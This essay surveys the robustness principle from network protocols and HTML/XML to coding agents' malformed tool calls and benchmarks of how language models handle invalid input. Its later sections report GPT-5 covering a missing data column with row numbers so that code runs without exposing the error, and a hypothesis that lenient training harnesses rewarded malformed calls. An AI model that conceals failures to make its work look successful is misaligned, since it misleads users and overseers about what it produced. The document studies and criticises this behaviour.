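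Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to updatable software. They grant that tolerance suits the early life of a protocol, when getting programs to work together matters more than a perfect specification, but they warn that faults in early programs are the most likely to spread. Their committee approved the document, but not unanimously, because some engineers worried about how broadly the advice applies.

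### Unseen faults and attackers

Eric Allman wrote the mail program Sendmail while the email standard was still taking shape. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, Allman (2011) imagines a message format with a spare field that senders must set to zero and receivers ignore. One careless sender leaves random data in the field, and everything works for years. Then version 3 of the protocol gives the field a meaning, and receivers treat the old sender's random data as instructions.

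The same example also supports tolerance. If receivers had required zero from the start, they would have rejected every version 3 message, and nobody could have introduced that version gradually. Allman concludes that the principle needs moderation, and he also gives examples of excessive strictness, such as websites that reject valid email addresses because they contain a plus sign.

His own program made the opposite mistake. When a sender's address had no domain (the part after the @), Sendmail added the local one. That was usually right within a single company but could be wrong on a machine handling mail for many organisations. Either way, developers of the faulty mail programs had little reason to fix them. Rebuilding an order's total from its lines carries the same risk.

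Security is another reason for strictness. Sassaman and colleagues argue that every program reading a message has to decide whether it can safely process the message, and that this becomes harder as the format becomes more complicated. For some formats, no program can tell valid messages from invalid ones in every case. Guessing what the sender meant can also be dangerous. If a message gives the length of a name before the name itself, and that length is too large, the program reads part of the next field as the name and may misread everything after it.

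"A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle" proposes replacing "be liberal" with "be definite about what you accept". It recommends keeping formats as simple as possible and generating the code that reads them from a formal grammar, instead of accumulating checks by hand. This rule still allows a program to accept the undefined fifth error code in RFC 1122's 1989 example, since an unknown value in a fixed-size field doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message.

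A related danger is that two programs may repair the same message differently. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) calls this a parser differential. Suppose an order arrives as `{"total": 750, "total": 7}`. If the fraud check reads the first total and the billing code reads the last, both run without error, and a customer can pay 7 for goods worth 750.

Allman wants programs to check even the parameters of their own functions, and Sassaman and colleagues agree. This advice conflicts with Meyer's objection to redundant checks. A check is easier to justify on a value that an attacker could have influenced than on a total that the shop calculated a moment earlier.

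### HTML and XML

The web has tried both policies. HTML is the language in which people write web pages, and it uses tags to mark how text should look. Someone might write:

```html
<b>Sale <i>today</b> only</i>
```

In HTML, it is an error to close a bold section before closing the italic section inside it, but for years no standard specified how browsers should handle this. *On error handling* (van Kesteren, 2006) describes how browsers invented their own ways of recovering, and how web developers came to rely on the results because they tested their pages against browsers and not against the specification. Developers of new browsers then had to work out what the most popular browser did and imitate it. *Everything You Know About XHTML Is Wrong*, from the book *HTML5: Up and Running*, estimates that over 99% of web pages came to contain at least one error, and says nobody fixed them because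 browsers displayed no error message.

XML, published in the late 1990s as a general format for structured data, took the strict approach. Lawson explains that a browser must stop reading at the first syntax error and report it. Writing `Games & Toys` instead of `Games &amp; Toys` is such an error. Critics called this draconian. James Clark, the technical lead of the group that designed XML, thought users and developers should be able to choose how to handle invalid data. According to the W3C, the web's standards body, he planned to keep offering that choice even if the specification forbade it.

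Berjon recalls in *Smothered in Hats* that people credited strictness with much of XML's reliability when programs exchanged data, since everyone knew how programs would treat a malformed document. Strictness caused trouble when the W3C rewrote HTML as a form of XML, called XHTML, and applied the same rule to pages that the public reads.

van Kesteren (2005) ran into the consequences while trying to buy games online. The shop's page contained an XML error and his browser refused to display it. The owner used Internet Explorer, which showed no error, so he had no idea that customers were being turned away. Defenders of strictness had promised that visible errors would get fixed quickly, but this one was visible only to people who could not fix it.

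Browser makers also had a reason to break the standard. van Kesteren (2007), who worked for the browser company Opera, complained in *XML 2.0* that mobile browsers read XHTML leniently despite the standard, while users blamed Opera for following it. His colleague Lie (2008) wrote that draconian handling "punishes users and rewards implementations that break the standard". Taylor (2008) replied that producing valid XML is entirely the producer's responsibility. Taylor is right that the mistake is the producer's, but strict handling kept readers from seeing the page.

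The web eventually settled on a different solution, in which the HTML standard specifies how browsers should process malformed pages so that they all recover in the same way. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish this from the robustness principle because browsers no longer depend on independently making the same guesses. Page authors still make mistakes and see few warnings, but developers of a new browser can read the rules instead of studying a competitor's browser.

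### When accepting bad data is the job

For some receivers, rejecting malformed input would defeat their purpose. Rosenthal (2017), in *Postel's Law again*, makes this argument about digital archives, which preserve web pages for later readers. Almost no HTML on the web conforms to the standard, so an archive that required site owners to fix their pages first would save very little. Rosenthal would even keep pages that may contain malicious software, since future scholars may want to study it. He accepts that this is risky and recommends sandboxing, or processing the pages in an isolated environment where they can do little damage.

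An archive stores the page unchanged and doesn't have to treat it as valid or calculate anything from it. The shop could likewise keep an unaltered copy of order 3, which would help whoever investigates the missing total. The harm begins when a program counts the order as 0.

Tolerance also works well for text displayed to a person, who can see an odd heading and carry on reading. *Postel's Law for AI-Written Documents* (2026) describes a page built to show a daily plan drafted by an AI assistant, and recommends keeping the content visible even if the assistant changes a heading.

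APNIC's *Lessons learned from the robustness principle* (2019), by the network architect Russ White, defends tolerance more broadly. White argues that because all software has defects, a network whose programs rejected every flawed message might be more correct but might never run. He suggests logging every error, however trivial, and regularly withdrawing support for old protocol versions, two measures that preserve the information silent tolerance discards.

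### One owner on both sides

Much of this history also applies within a single program. When the shop's `order_total` function returns 0 for a missing total, it acts like a tolerant receiver, and the code that builds the orders is the faulty sender. The programmer responsible for that code sees no error, so the bug remains.

Other code can come to depend on the fault too. Suppose a colleague notices that damaged orders have a total of 0 and makes the warehouse program hold every such order for inspection. This works until the shop tries to send a free sample, whose total really is 0, and the sample never leaves the warehouse. If someone then corrects `order_total` to raise an exception for damaged orders, the warehouse program crashes. Coding agents, which often extend code that other agents wrote, can adopt such a convention as easily as a colleague can.

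But Postel's excuse mostly does not apply here. He wrote for programmers who could not change the software at the other end. The shop's owner can have someone find the line that loses the total, fix it and test both functions the same afternoon. Customers also have no lenient alternative to a strict `order_total` to switch to, so the incentive that defeated XHTML is missing. And someone who can act on an exception sees it during development, unlike the error on the games shop's page.

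The boundary is less clear when a program uses a library that someone else maintains, a service run by another company, or records that an old version saved years ago. The program can't change these, so some tolerance may be unavoidable. Even then, Postel's 1980 test allows only input whose meaning is clear, such as the date 2026-3-4. A missing total does not mean 0, so a function that returns 0 in its place is making up a value.

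### Malformed tool calls

Developers of coding agents are now having the same argument about the tool calls that models write. To read or edit a file, a model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness, the program that runs the model, checks the call against the tool's schema (its list of fields and their types) before carrying it out. Models sometimes get the format wrong, and developers disagree about whether the harness should correct the call or send it back.

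One argument for correcting mistakes is that many of them are small. trungutt (2026), a developer working on Docker's agent, found in *repair malformed JSON in edit_file tool call arguments* that 11 of 53 calls to a file-editing tool were malformed, typically because of one misplaced bracket. The same developer's *generic input-shape repair for tool calls* (2026) deals with four common mistakes across all the agent's tools. For example, if a model writes `"paths": "foo"` where the schema requires a list, the harness changes it to `"paths": ["foo"]`.

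Under Docker's design, the harness first tries to read the call strictly, and it repairs only fields that don't fit the schema. The order matters when, for example, a model calls a tool to save the text `[1,2,3]` in a file. A harness that repaired everything in advance might turn the text into a list and write the wrong thing to disk. Docker's harness leaves the text alone because it already fits the schema. If a repair doesn't produce a valid call, the model receives the original error. The harness also logs each repair so developers can see which models make which mistakes, but logging doesn't correct the model.

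*Beyond Prompts* (2026) provides some evidence that correcting malformed tool calls helps. On BFCL, a benchmark that scores tool calls for exact correctness, better prompts alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points. Adding code that rewrote malformed calls raised it by 14.2. But the benchmark counts a corrected call as a success, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform with a tool that doesn't correct its calls.

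tianpan.co's *Be Strict in What Your Tools Accept* (2026) argues for rejection on the grounds that Postel's reasoning no longer applies. His sender was out of reach, whereas a model can read an error message and try again within seconds. Silent correction also hides a rise in mistakes after a model update or a confusing change to a tool's description. In a companion post, *Postel's Law Is a Liability at the Tool Boundary*, the blog adds that an accepted bad call stays in the conversation, where the model may imitate it. Its example is a payment tool that requires a whole number of cents and receives `"1,050.00"`. A lenient tool has to guess whether this means 1,050 dollars or 1,050 cents. Nobody has to guess what `"paths": "foo"` means, which makes Docker's repair much easier to defend.

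The blog is too optimistic about how readily models correct themselves. In an example from *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), an agent called a tool it did not have, was told the tool was "not found", and made the identical call nine more times until the run ended. The wording of the rejection makes a large difference. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play 50 text-based games in which a checker rejected invalid moves. Feedback that gave the error's location, the value received and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other, compared with raw error messages. Without the alternatives, most of the gain disappeared.

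The message also has to reach the model. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, once allowed harnesses to intercept some errors about invalid arguments. Its proposal *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* describes the code editor Cursor asking a flight-booking tool for dates in 2024, which had already passed, and repeating the request three times because the model never saw why it was refused. As with the games shop, the error was reported to the wrong party. The standard now has tools return such errors to the model.

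Silent changes can also lead investigators to blame the wrong component. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands that agents had run on Windows computers. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, altered 12.0% of the Bash commands containing code, escape sequences or long text before they reached the program that ran them. When the alteration affected backslashes, 80.7% of the commands did the wrong thing without any reported error. An analysis based only on the logs attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the alterations had caused more than half. These alterations were accidental, but a harness that deliberately rewrites calls without recording the changes creates the same difficulty for anyone investigating a failure. Yang and colleagues built a tool that either delivers a command exactly as the model wrote it or refuses to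 run it.

Leniency may have made newer models worse at following schemas. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) found that two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` when editing files through Pi, an open-source harness. Older Claude models did not. In the calls he inspected, the edits were correct, but Pi rejected them because of the extra fields. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edits failed this way.

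Ronacher noticed that Claude Code silently drops unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for other fields. If Anthropic trained the newer models in a similar harness, he suggests, a malformed tool call could still complete the task and earn its reward, so training would do little to discourage it. That would be the decay that Thomson and Schinazi describe. The training process would tolerate errors as receivers do in their account, and other harnesses would come under pressure to do the same. Developers of the Zed editor have already added a guard for lists that models send as text.

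This is a hypothesis, since Ronacher could not observe the training. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) supports part of it. The study gave eleven models the same tasks with equivalent tools arranged in different ways, and success ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the arrangement. Further training helped only with arrangements that appeared in the training data. Models evidently come to depend on particular formats, but the experiment didn't vary how tolerant of errors the harness was during training. A Hacker News commenter proposed removing the corrections from the training environment, which would also be a good test of Ronacher's explanation.

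Developers can prevent many malformed calls by restricting what a model can write. Anthropic's strict mode appears to block any field that is not in the schema as the model produces its answer, and the invented fields disappeared when Ronacher turned it on. But a schema cannot express every rule. A flight date can have the right format and still be in the past, so the booking tool has to check the date and return an error explaining any rejection to the model.

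## Controlled tests with invalid input and missing data

Researchers can test whether language models write checks for invalid input, such as a past date in a booking tool, by giving a model a programming task and running the resulting code on bad data. They know exactly which condition the data breaks, which is seldom true of a bug in a real project.

### Inputs that break chosen conditions

*ContractEval*, a benchmark by Soohan Lim and colleagues, does this for 364 small Python tasks. The tasks come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two widely used collections in which a task has a description, a correct reference solution, ordinary tests and, often, assertions that say which inputs are valid. One task asks for the area of a cone's sloping side. Its reference solution, without the error messages, is:

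```python
def lateralsurface_cone(r, h):
    assert isinstance(r, (int, float))
    assert isinstance(h, (int, float))
    assert r > 0
    assert h > 0
    l = math.sqrt(r * r + h * h)
    return math.pi * r * l
```

A cone with radius 3 and height 4 has a side area of about 47.1. If someone deletes the four assertions and enters a radius of -3, the function returns -47.1 without any error.

To produce bad inputs, OpenAI's model o4-mini first translates the assertions into logical formulas. Then, for each combination of assertions to break, an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for an input that breaks those assertions and satisfies all the others. A task with n assertions has 2^n - 1 combinations, so the cone task has 15. Seven of these are impossible because they contain a contradiction. For example, a radius that isn't a number cannot be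 greater than 0, so no input can break the first assertion and satisfy the third.

The researchers then run each input through the reference solution twice. The input must trigger the intended assertion, and the code must run normally when the assertions are removed. Text fails the second requirement because Python can't multiply text by text and would stop even without the assertions. For the cone, the only bad inputs left are those with a radius that isn't positive, a height that isn't positive, or both. This step cut the benchmark from 419 tasks to 364. It also makes the test fairer, since unguarded code can process the remaining inputs without anyone noticing.

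The method uses a solver to generate inputs that break the intended assertions more precisely. When o4-mini generated bad inputs directly, almost 98% of them broke some assertion, but often not the intended ones. On how closely the broken assertions matched the intended ones, o4-mini alone scored 73% and the solver method scored 85%.

### From none to about half

Five open-source models each wrote one program per task. The benchmark reports each model's pass@1, the share of tasks for which its program passes all the ordinary tests, which contain only valid inputs. It also reports the share of invalid inputs that the model's programs reject.

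The researchers compared three prompts: the original task description, a restatement that spelled out the contract, and a version that added a few bad inputs, each labelled with the error the function should raise. Results for the third prompt come from an earlier version of the paper. Each cell gives pass@1 and then the share of bad inputs rejected, in per cent.

| Model | Original description | Contract stated | Contract and examples |
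|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 14B) | 80.8 / 0 | 73.3 / 27.2 | 70.9 / 52.7 |
| gemma-3 (12B) | 81.8 / 0 | 74.8 / 22.7 | 69.6 / 48.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.4 / 0 | 71.3 / 40.7 | 73.0 / 50.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 76.0 / 0 | 70.8 / 38.2 | 73.2 / 50.9 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 74.8 / 0 | 70.6 / 24.3 | 69.7 / 51.8 |

The examples seem to help only when the prompt also states the contract. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers added examples of bad inputs to the original description without stating the contract, and the models' code still rejected nothing.

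Models checked more inputs with the third prompt, but their pass@1 was 2 to 12 percentage points lower than with the original description. In one task, for example, the function must square a list's elements at positions divisible by 3, cube those at other positions divisible by 4, and add everything up. When a model was given the contract only in words, it got the arithmetic right but wrote no checks. When it was also given examples, it wrote the checks but got the conditions for squaring and cubing wrong, so elements at positions divisible by both 3 and 4 were added unchanged. For the list `[2]`, whose only element is at position 0, the function returns 2 instead of 4.

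Asking for the function first and the checks in a second message recovered some of the loss. Pass@1 rose by an average of 1.8 points compared with the third prompt, while the share of bad inputs rejected usually fell by a few points. Telling the models to reason step by step mostly lowered results, and the two Phi-4 models dropped to between 0 and 4% on both measures. Scores that low look more like the result of unusable output than of how the models handled checks. The study capped replies at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it writes any code.

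When the prompt included the contract, only 51 to 59% of the programs that passed every ordinary test also rejected every bad input.

### Whose job was the check?

The zeros in the first column are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added the assertions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to keep invalid inputs out of the tests, arguing that such inputs can cause undefined behaviour and are "unreasonable to use for evaluating" a model's code. ContractEval uses the same assertions but requires the code to reject those inputs.

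Under Meyer's rule, a function has to check its inputs only if its contract says so. Richter and Wehrheim (2025) write in *Beyond Postconditions* that Python programmers normally leave this to the caller and seldom validate a function's inputs. A model that leaves out an assertion nobody requested is therefore writing ordinary Python, whereas adding four assertions to every small function would be the defensive programming that Meyer criticized.

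Stating the contract doesn't fully settle whether the function or its caller should check the input. For a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, the second prompt said that the first input "must be a non-empty string". A programmer could read this as an instruction to check or as a promise about what callers will supply. Only the third prompt included examples showing that the function itself should raise an error. With those examples, the models rejected about half of the bad inputs. This is the more serious result because the examples leave little doubt about who should check. The researchers didn't give the same prompts to human programmers, so we can't tell how unusual a score of 50% is.

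Another difficulty with the scoring is that code can reject bad input without an explicit check. For the same string function, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, given only the written contract, wrote code that checked that the first input was not empty and the second was one character long, but not that they were strings. *ContractEval* presents this as a failure to enforce the contract, giving `remove_Occ(2.0, 3.0)` as a call the function should reject. But the code begins by measuring the length of the first input, which raises a `TypeError` in Python if the input is a number. The program stops at the bad value, and the error shows where. For someone running the shop's revenue report, that is a rejection, though not a very informative one. Running the reference solution twice removes many such cases from the final score, but a model's program may crash where the reference solution would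 not.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the benchmark counts a `ValueError`, the exception Python programmers normally use for a bad argument, as a rejection. It defines rejection in one place as raising an `AssertionError` and elsewhere also allows "an explicit rejection". If only assertion errors count, a function that rejects a negative radius with a `ValueError` scores no better than one that returns -47.1. All five models also scored exactly 0 when the researchers compared the text of the models' checks with the reference assertions, which suggests that the models wrote no assertions. They may still have written a few checks that raise a `ValueError`.

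The score doesn't distinguish masking invalid input from ignoring it, since both count as failures to reject. Most of the paper's examples show ignoring. In one, a function meant to find duplicates in a list of numbers also accepts text and gives a plausible answer, which many Python programmers would consider convenient.

### What models write when asked for preconditions

Perhaps the models leave out checks because they cannot tell which inputs are invalid. Richter and Wehrheim tested something close to this on the 164 tasks of HumanEval+. They showed three models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and the open-source CodeQwen 2.5) the first line and description of each function, but not its body, and asked for a formal specification. One function returns the largest prime factor of a number n, and its author assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime.

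With a prompt from earlier research that asked only for postconditions, 75.8 to 82.0% of the specifications allowed inputs that the reference precondition excludes. With Richter and Wehrheim's own prompt, which also asked for preconditions and supplied a template with a place for them, the share fell to 10.4 to 12.4%. Because the earlier prompt did not ask for preconditions, the higher figure is not evidence that models write overly permissive ones.

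The researchers used CrossHair, which searches for inputs on which a Python program breaks its specification. If CrossHair found no counterexample on the reference solution within 60 seconds, they counted the specification as sound, meaning that it admits only valid inputs and is true of the correct program. The search may have missed some permissive preconditions, so the true share could be higher than 12%.

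Without preconditions, CrossHair reported failures on inputs the functions were not meant to handle, which could hide real bugs. For the prime-factor function, it reported a bug at n = 1, although the function was correct for every number it was meant to handle. A function that converts the time into the angles of a clock's hands had a real bug from 12 o'clock onwards, but with only a postcondition, CrossHair reported a failure at the invalid time -1:-1:-1. After a model added the precondition that hours run from 0 to 23, CrossHair reported 12:00:00, which exposed the bug. Across 31 real bugs in student-level programs, CrossHair found 14 using specifications with preconditions, compared with 3 to 5 using postconditions alone.

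The template turned any broken precondition into a `ValueError`, so a model that filled it in was writing code that rejects invalid input. The zeros in ContractEval are therefore probably due more to how the models interpreted the task than to ignorance of which inputs were valid. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but CodeQwen 2.5 is also an open model and was about as good as GPT-5 at excluding invalid inputs. Some systems use this ability, such as the one in *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026), which has a model write a contract before any code exists.

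In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for preconditions that were too strict as well as too loose. Their 189 tasks use Lean, a programming language that can check proofs about programs. One function removes the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. The correct precondition is that k is smaller than the list's size. In a five-element list, "smaller than the size plus one" is too loose because it admits position 5, where there is nothing to remove. "Smaller than the size minus one" is too strict because it excludes position 4, the last element.

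The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification free of both faults on its first attempt in 52.3% of the tasks. That figure covers preconditions and postconditions together, and the models generally did worse on postconditions, so much of the failure was probably in describing what a program should produce. The figure is not evidence that models tend to accept too much.

Researchers need a reference specification for such comparisons because a proof checker cannot determine whether a contract is useful. *VerusEval* (2026), a framework for judging specifications that models write for Rust programs, starts from this problem. A program can satisfy its contract because the contract requires nothing of it, as in the extreme case of Meyer's precondition "false".

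### A column that does not exist

In ContractEval, a model has to add a missing check. Jamie Twiss's article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (2026), describes a test of the opposite situation, in which the program has already rejected the data and the user asks the model to fix the error. A short Python program loaded a table with pandas and tried to add 1 to every value in a column called `index_value`. The table had no such column, so pandas stopped with an error.

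No change to the program can supply the missing data. A model could help by saying that the column is missing, printing the names of the existing columns, or letting the program fail with a clearer message. Twiss gave the problem to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for finished code without commentary.

GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 exposed the problem in most of their trials. GPT-5 produced a program that ran every time, by replacing the missing column with the row index, which is the number pandas gives each row. In outline, its fix was:

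```python
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

Suppose the missing column should have held delivery times of 3, 10 and 5 days for three orders, and the shop allows an extra day for each. The correct results are 4, 11 and 6. Pandas numbers the rows 0, 1 and 2, so the repaired program adds one to the row numbers and gives 1, 2 and 3. These are believable delivery times, and the output doesn't show that they came from row numbers.

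GPT-5 hid the cause of an exception that pandas had already raised, which is a clear case of masking. Unlike the models in ContractEval, it can't be excused on the grounds that exposing the problem required an assertion nobody had requested. Twiss suspects that training on users' reactions has taught models to favour code that runs.

Ten trials are enough to show that GPT-5 usually made the substitution with this prompt. A model that made it only 75% of the time would do so in all ten trials about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). The trials cannot show how often GPT-5 would hide missing data in other programs, because all ten used the same program.

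The program was also an awkward choice because a reader could reasonably guess that `index_value` was a mistaken name for the pandas row index, in which case GPT-5 fixed a typo. Making that guess without saying so was still risky. A column called `delivery_days` would have made a better test, since nobody could mistake it for a row number.

The ban on commentary also matters because it ruled out the simplest honest answer, which was to explain the problem in words. It doesn't fully explain the results, since the older models received the same instruction and mostly still revealed the problem. But a newer model may follow instructions more literally, and it could read "fix this and return only code" as a request for a program that runs. Repeating the test with commentary allowed would distinguish obedience from a preference for hiding errors.

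A coding agent could have opened the data file, seen that the column was missing and looked elsewhere in the project for a likely source. Twiss's models and those in ContractEval answered from a prompt alone. They also date from 2025 or earlier, and the five in ContractEval are small. Their scores are a poor guide to the agents that programmers were using by late 2026.

### Longer tasks with more rules

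Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, did test agents, on a job much larger than a single function. The agents had to build the server side of a blogging site, with users, articles, comments and tags. The site's 19 operations stayed the same in every task, while the rules about how to build it varied. In the loosest version, the instructions named only a web framework, a ready-made base for building web services. Stricter versions could require:

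- four separate layers of code, with rules about which layer may use which
- a particular database, PostgreSQL or SQLite
- a particular library for converting between database rows and objects in the program

The researchers set 80 of these tasks across eight frameworks. They sent each finished server 32 requests, checked 291 facts about its replies, and used separate programs to test whether the code followed the rules.

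Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the checks in the loosest version. Their scores fell by an average of 30 percentage points between that version and the strictest one. Qwen3-Coder-Next, in the minimal agent program Mini-SWE-Agent, fell from 86.4% to 46.1%. The most resilient combination, MiniMax-M2.5 with the fuller agent program OpenHands, still passed 78.6% of the checks in the strictest version, but only 8.3% of its runs in that version passed every check.

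The fall called "constraint decay" came mostly from sites that were built in the required way but didn't work, rather than from agents forgetting the rules as they went along. The scoring gave a run zero if it broke a structural rule, but removing this penalty only reduced the average fall from 30 points to 28. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 categorize the failures in 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next and 28 by MiniMax-M2.5. Rule violations accounted for 1% of the Qwen3-Coder-Next failures and none of the MiniMax-M2.5 failures.

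In both groups, about 71% of the failures were logic errors, meaning that the server started and accepted requests but behaved wrongly. Database work caused much of the trouble. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by an average of 19 points compared with otherwise identical tasks, while SQLite lowered it by 14 and the layers by 9. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, about a quarter of the logic errors were queries that ran without raising an error but returned the wrong data.

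Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because the framework Fastify rejects a certain kind of request if its body is empty, and the agent's code did not allow for this. This strict default made otherwise correct code fail, but the error was easy to trace.

Agents also struggled to restore features that Dente and colleagues had removed from working versions of the site. Only GPT-5.2 with OpenHands succeeded more than half the time, at 55%.

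These structural rules govern how code is organized, not which data is valid, so an order's total can be wrong even in a program with four perfectly separated layers. The study is relevant to malformed state mainly because the agents created some. In about 10% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors, the server confirmed a change that was missing from its later replies, much as the shop's code computes a total and then loses it. The tests caught these errors by comparing replies, but did not measure whether the agents' own code would have detected the inconsistency.

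## Comparisons of agent-written and human-written code

Researchers know which condition they broke in a controlled test, but they have no record of broken conditions for a finished project. Comparisons of agents' code with human code in finished projects therefore have to count things that are easier to find, such as suspicious exception handlers, comments from a review tool or later corrections. Most of these counts measure something broader than tolerance of malformed state, though a few come close to measuring it.

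Many of the comparisons also use the same public dataset, AIDev, which contains pull requests that five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) submitted to projects on GitHub. Researchers mostly use the part from December 2024 to July 2025, which covers early versions of these products. Studies that reach the same conclusion may have analyzed the same pull requests.

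### AIRA's fifteen checks

AIRA, a scanner that applies fixed rules to a program's text without running it, is the closest to the question because Parris designed it to find code that conceals its own failures. The table lists its 15 checks and the severity AIRA gives their findings. Parris compared 955 files that agents had worked on with 955 files by people, and the last two columns show how often each group failed a check. He published these counts for only six checks.

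| What the check looks for | Severity | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions caught too broadly or discarded | varies | 263 | 185 |
| Safety rules relaxed in test or development settings | high | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | medium | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output presented as normal | medium | 43 | 45 |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | low | 33 | 35 |
| Empty return values that could mean "absent" or "failed" | medium | 30 | 32 |
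| Success reported after a critical step failed | high | – | – |
| Audit records that can disappear silently | high | – | – |
| Switches that bypass safeguards | high | – | – |
| Start-up code that catches a failure and continues | high | – | – |
| Decisions that depend on random settings | high | – | – |
| Repeated writes with no guard against duplicates | high | – | – |
| Fewer tests for failures than for normal use | varies | – | – |
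| Parallel copies of logic that have drifted apart | a person decides | – | – |
| Output that nobody can trace to its source | a person decides | – | – |

AIRA's exception check targets code like the handler that turns every exception into `revenue = 0`. But none of its 15 checks compares an order's total with its lines, so the single line of pandas that silently skips the missing total would pass them all. AIRA therefore provides some evidence about masking malformed state but almost none about ignoring it.

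### A pilot and a matched comparison

Parris began with a pilot of 300 files per group, split equally among Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The agent files came from merged pull requests in AIDev, and the human files came from repositories whose latest commit was before January 2022. The scanner reported 0.267 high-severity findings per agent file and 0.203 per human file.

The pilot was weak evidence. JavaScript showed a large gap (0.54 against 0.17), but Python showed none. In TypeScript the human files did worse, though one file accounted for 22 of their 32 high-severity findings. The human files also had more medium-severity findings than the agent files (195 against 148) and more findings overall (279 against 252).

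For the second comparison, Parris built a new human group from files in human-written pull requests. He matched them to the agent files by language and size and took at most four from any repository. This time the agent files had 0.435 high-severity findings each and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8, and the agent rate was higher in all three languages. Agent-written Python had 0.293 high-severity findings per file, nearly three times its rate in the pilot, although both samples came from AIDev. Parris doesn't give a margin of error for the gap between agent and human files, which is needed when a rate varies this much between samples.

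Several results do not fit the complaint about agents. Fallbacks and ambiguous return values were about equally common in agent-written and human-written code, although `order_total` returning 0 for a missing record is a clear example of both. Human code did worse on unsupervised background tasks. The headline figure would not have shown a difference in fallbacks, because it counts only high-severity findings and AIRA rates fallbacks as low severity.

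The headline ratio of 1.8 also counts every finding, so a file with ten bad exception handlers adds ten. The table seems to count each file at most once per check. In Parris's earlier audit of six company systems, fallbacks are the only source of low-severity findings. The agent files here had 65 low-severity findings but only 33 fallback failures, which suggests that the failures count files rather than findings. On that reading, about 28% of agent files and 19% of human files failed the exception check, a ratio of 1.4. This is smaller than 1.8 but depends less on a few very bad files.

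### How far to trust the scanner

AIRA's rules are heuristic, and Parris acknowledges that some of the patterns it flags are harmless or intended. An exception handler may be the right response to an unreliable network, for example. Files that call web services need more handlers than files that do arithmetic, and the matching ignored each file's purpose. If agents were given more networking work, they would fail the exception check more often even if they were no more inclined to hide bugs.

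The two groups also came from different projects. The agent files came from 135 repositories, about seven from each, and the human files from 279. Habits differ between projects, which can distort the comparison. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Overall, pull requests with and without agent involvement changed test code almost equally often (60.1% against 59.4%). Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. The overall figures hid this difference because agents were more common in some projects than others. The same effect could shrink, enlarge or reverse AIRA's gap.

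Parris proposed the hypothesis, derived the checks from it, wrote the scanner and ran the comparison himself. He did publish results that count against his hypothesis, and the scanner is open source, so others could repeat the work. It would be most useful for independent programmers to read a few hundred flagged handlers, without knowing who wrote them, and record how many hide a broken invariant. Even a clear result would not settle whether Parris is right that human raters trained models to avoid visible failure, because finished code doesn't show how training shaped it.

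In a side test, Parris had a language model, MiniMax M2, apply the same checks to code from the system that had prompted the project. On three files short enough for the model to read whole, the scanner recorded 22 failed checks, but the model judged that the code passed 17 of them. On the full repository, the scanner reported 3,297 findings and the model none, but most of that code didn't fit in the model's prompt. Parris concludes that models overlook concealed failures when they judge code as well as when they write it. The scanner may equally have flagged sound code, since nobody independent examined the 17 disputed results. A test of one model on three files is also too small to show that language models review code poorly.

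### Which way CodeRabbit's result runs

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI help with 150 that showed none. The company, which sells an AI code review tool, counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the other.

CodeRabbit's report found that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests, which often lacked early returns, checks for missing values and other guardrails. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also describes the gaps as nearly doubling. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit sponsored, says that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors", which taken literally means the opposite. The article lists this among AI's alarming faults, so the sentence is probably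 missing a word or two and was meant to report the same finding.

CodeRabbit reports that AI code has too few checks, and AIRA reports that it has too many handlers that swallow exceptions, but the same program can have both problems.

CodeRabbit's result is still poor evidence that agents tolerate malformed state, because code is sometimes stricter without a check. For example, without its three checks, `order_total` would stop with an error at order 3 instead of returning 0.

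Researchers working with the automotive company AUMOVIO ran into this problem when they scored code written for cars in *Generation and Verification* (2026). Two automatic checkers found 2.45 and 2.20 rule violations per function in the company's production C code, and 1.31 and 0.84 in code from a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned for the task. The generated functions tested their inputs for missing values and out-of-range numbers, which lowered their violation counts. The engineers had often left out such tests because the invariant was guaranteed elsewhere, for example by every caller. Meyer recommends this division of labour, but a tool that examines one function at a time marks it as a fault. On C++ code, where the rules were more about design conventions, the human engineers scored best.

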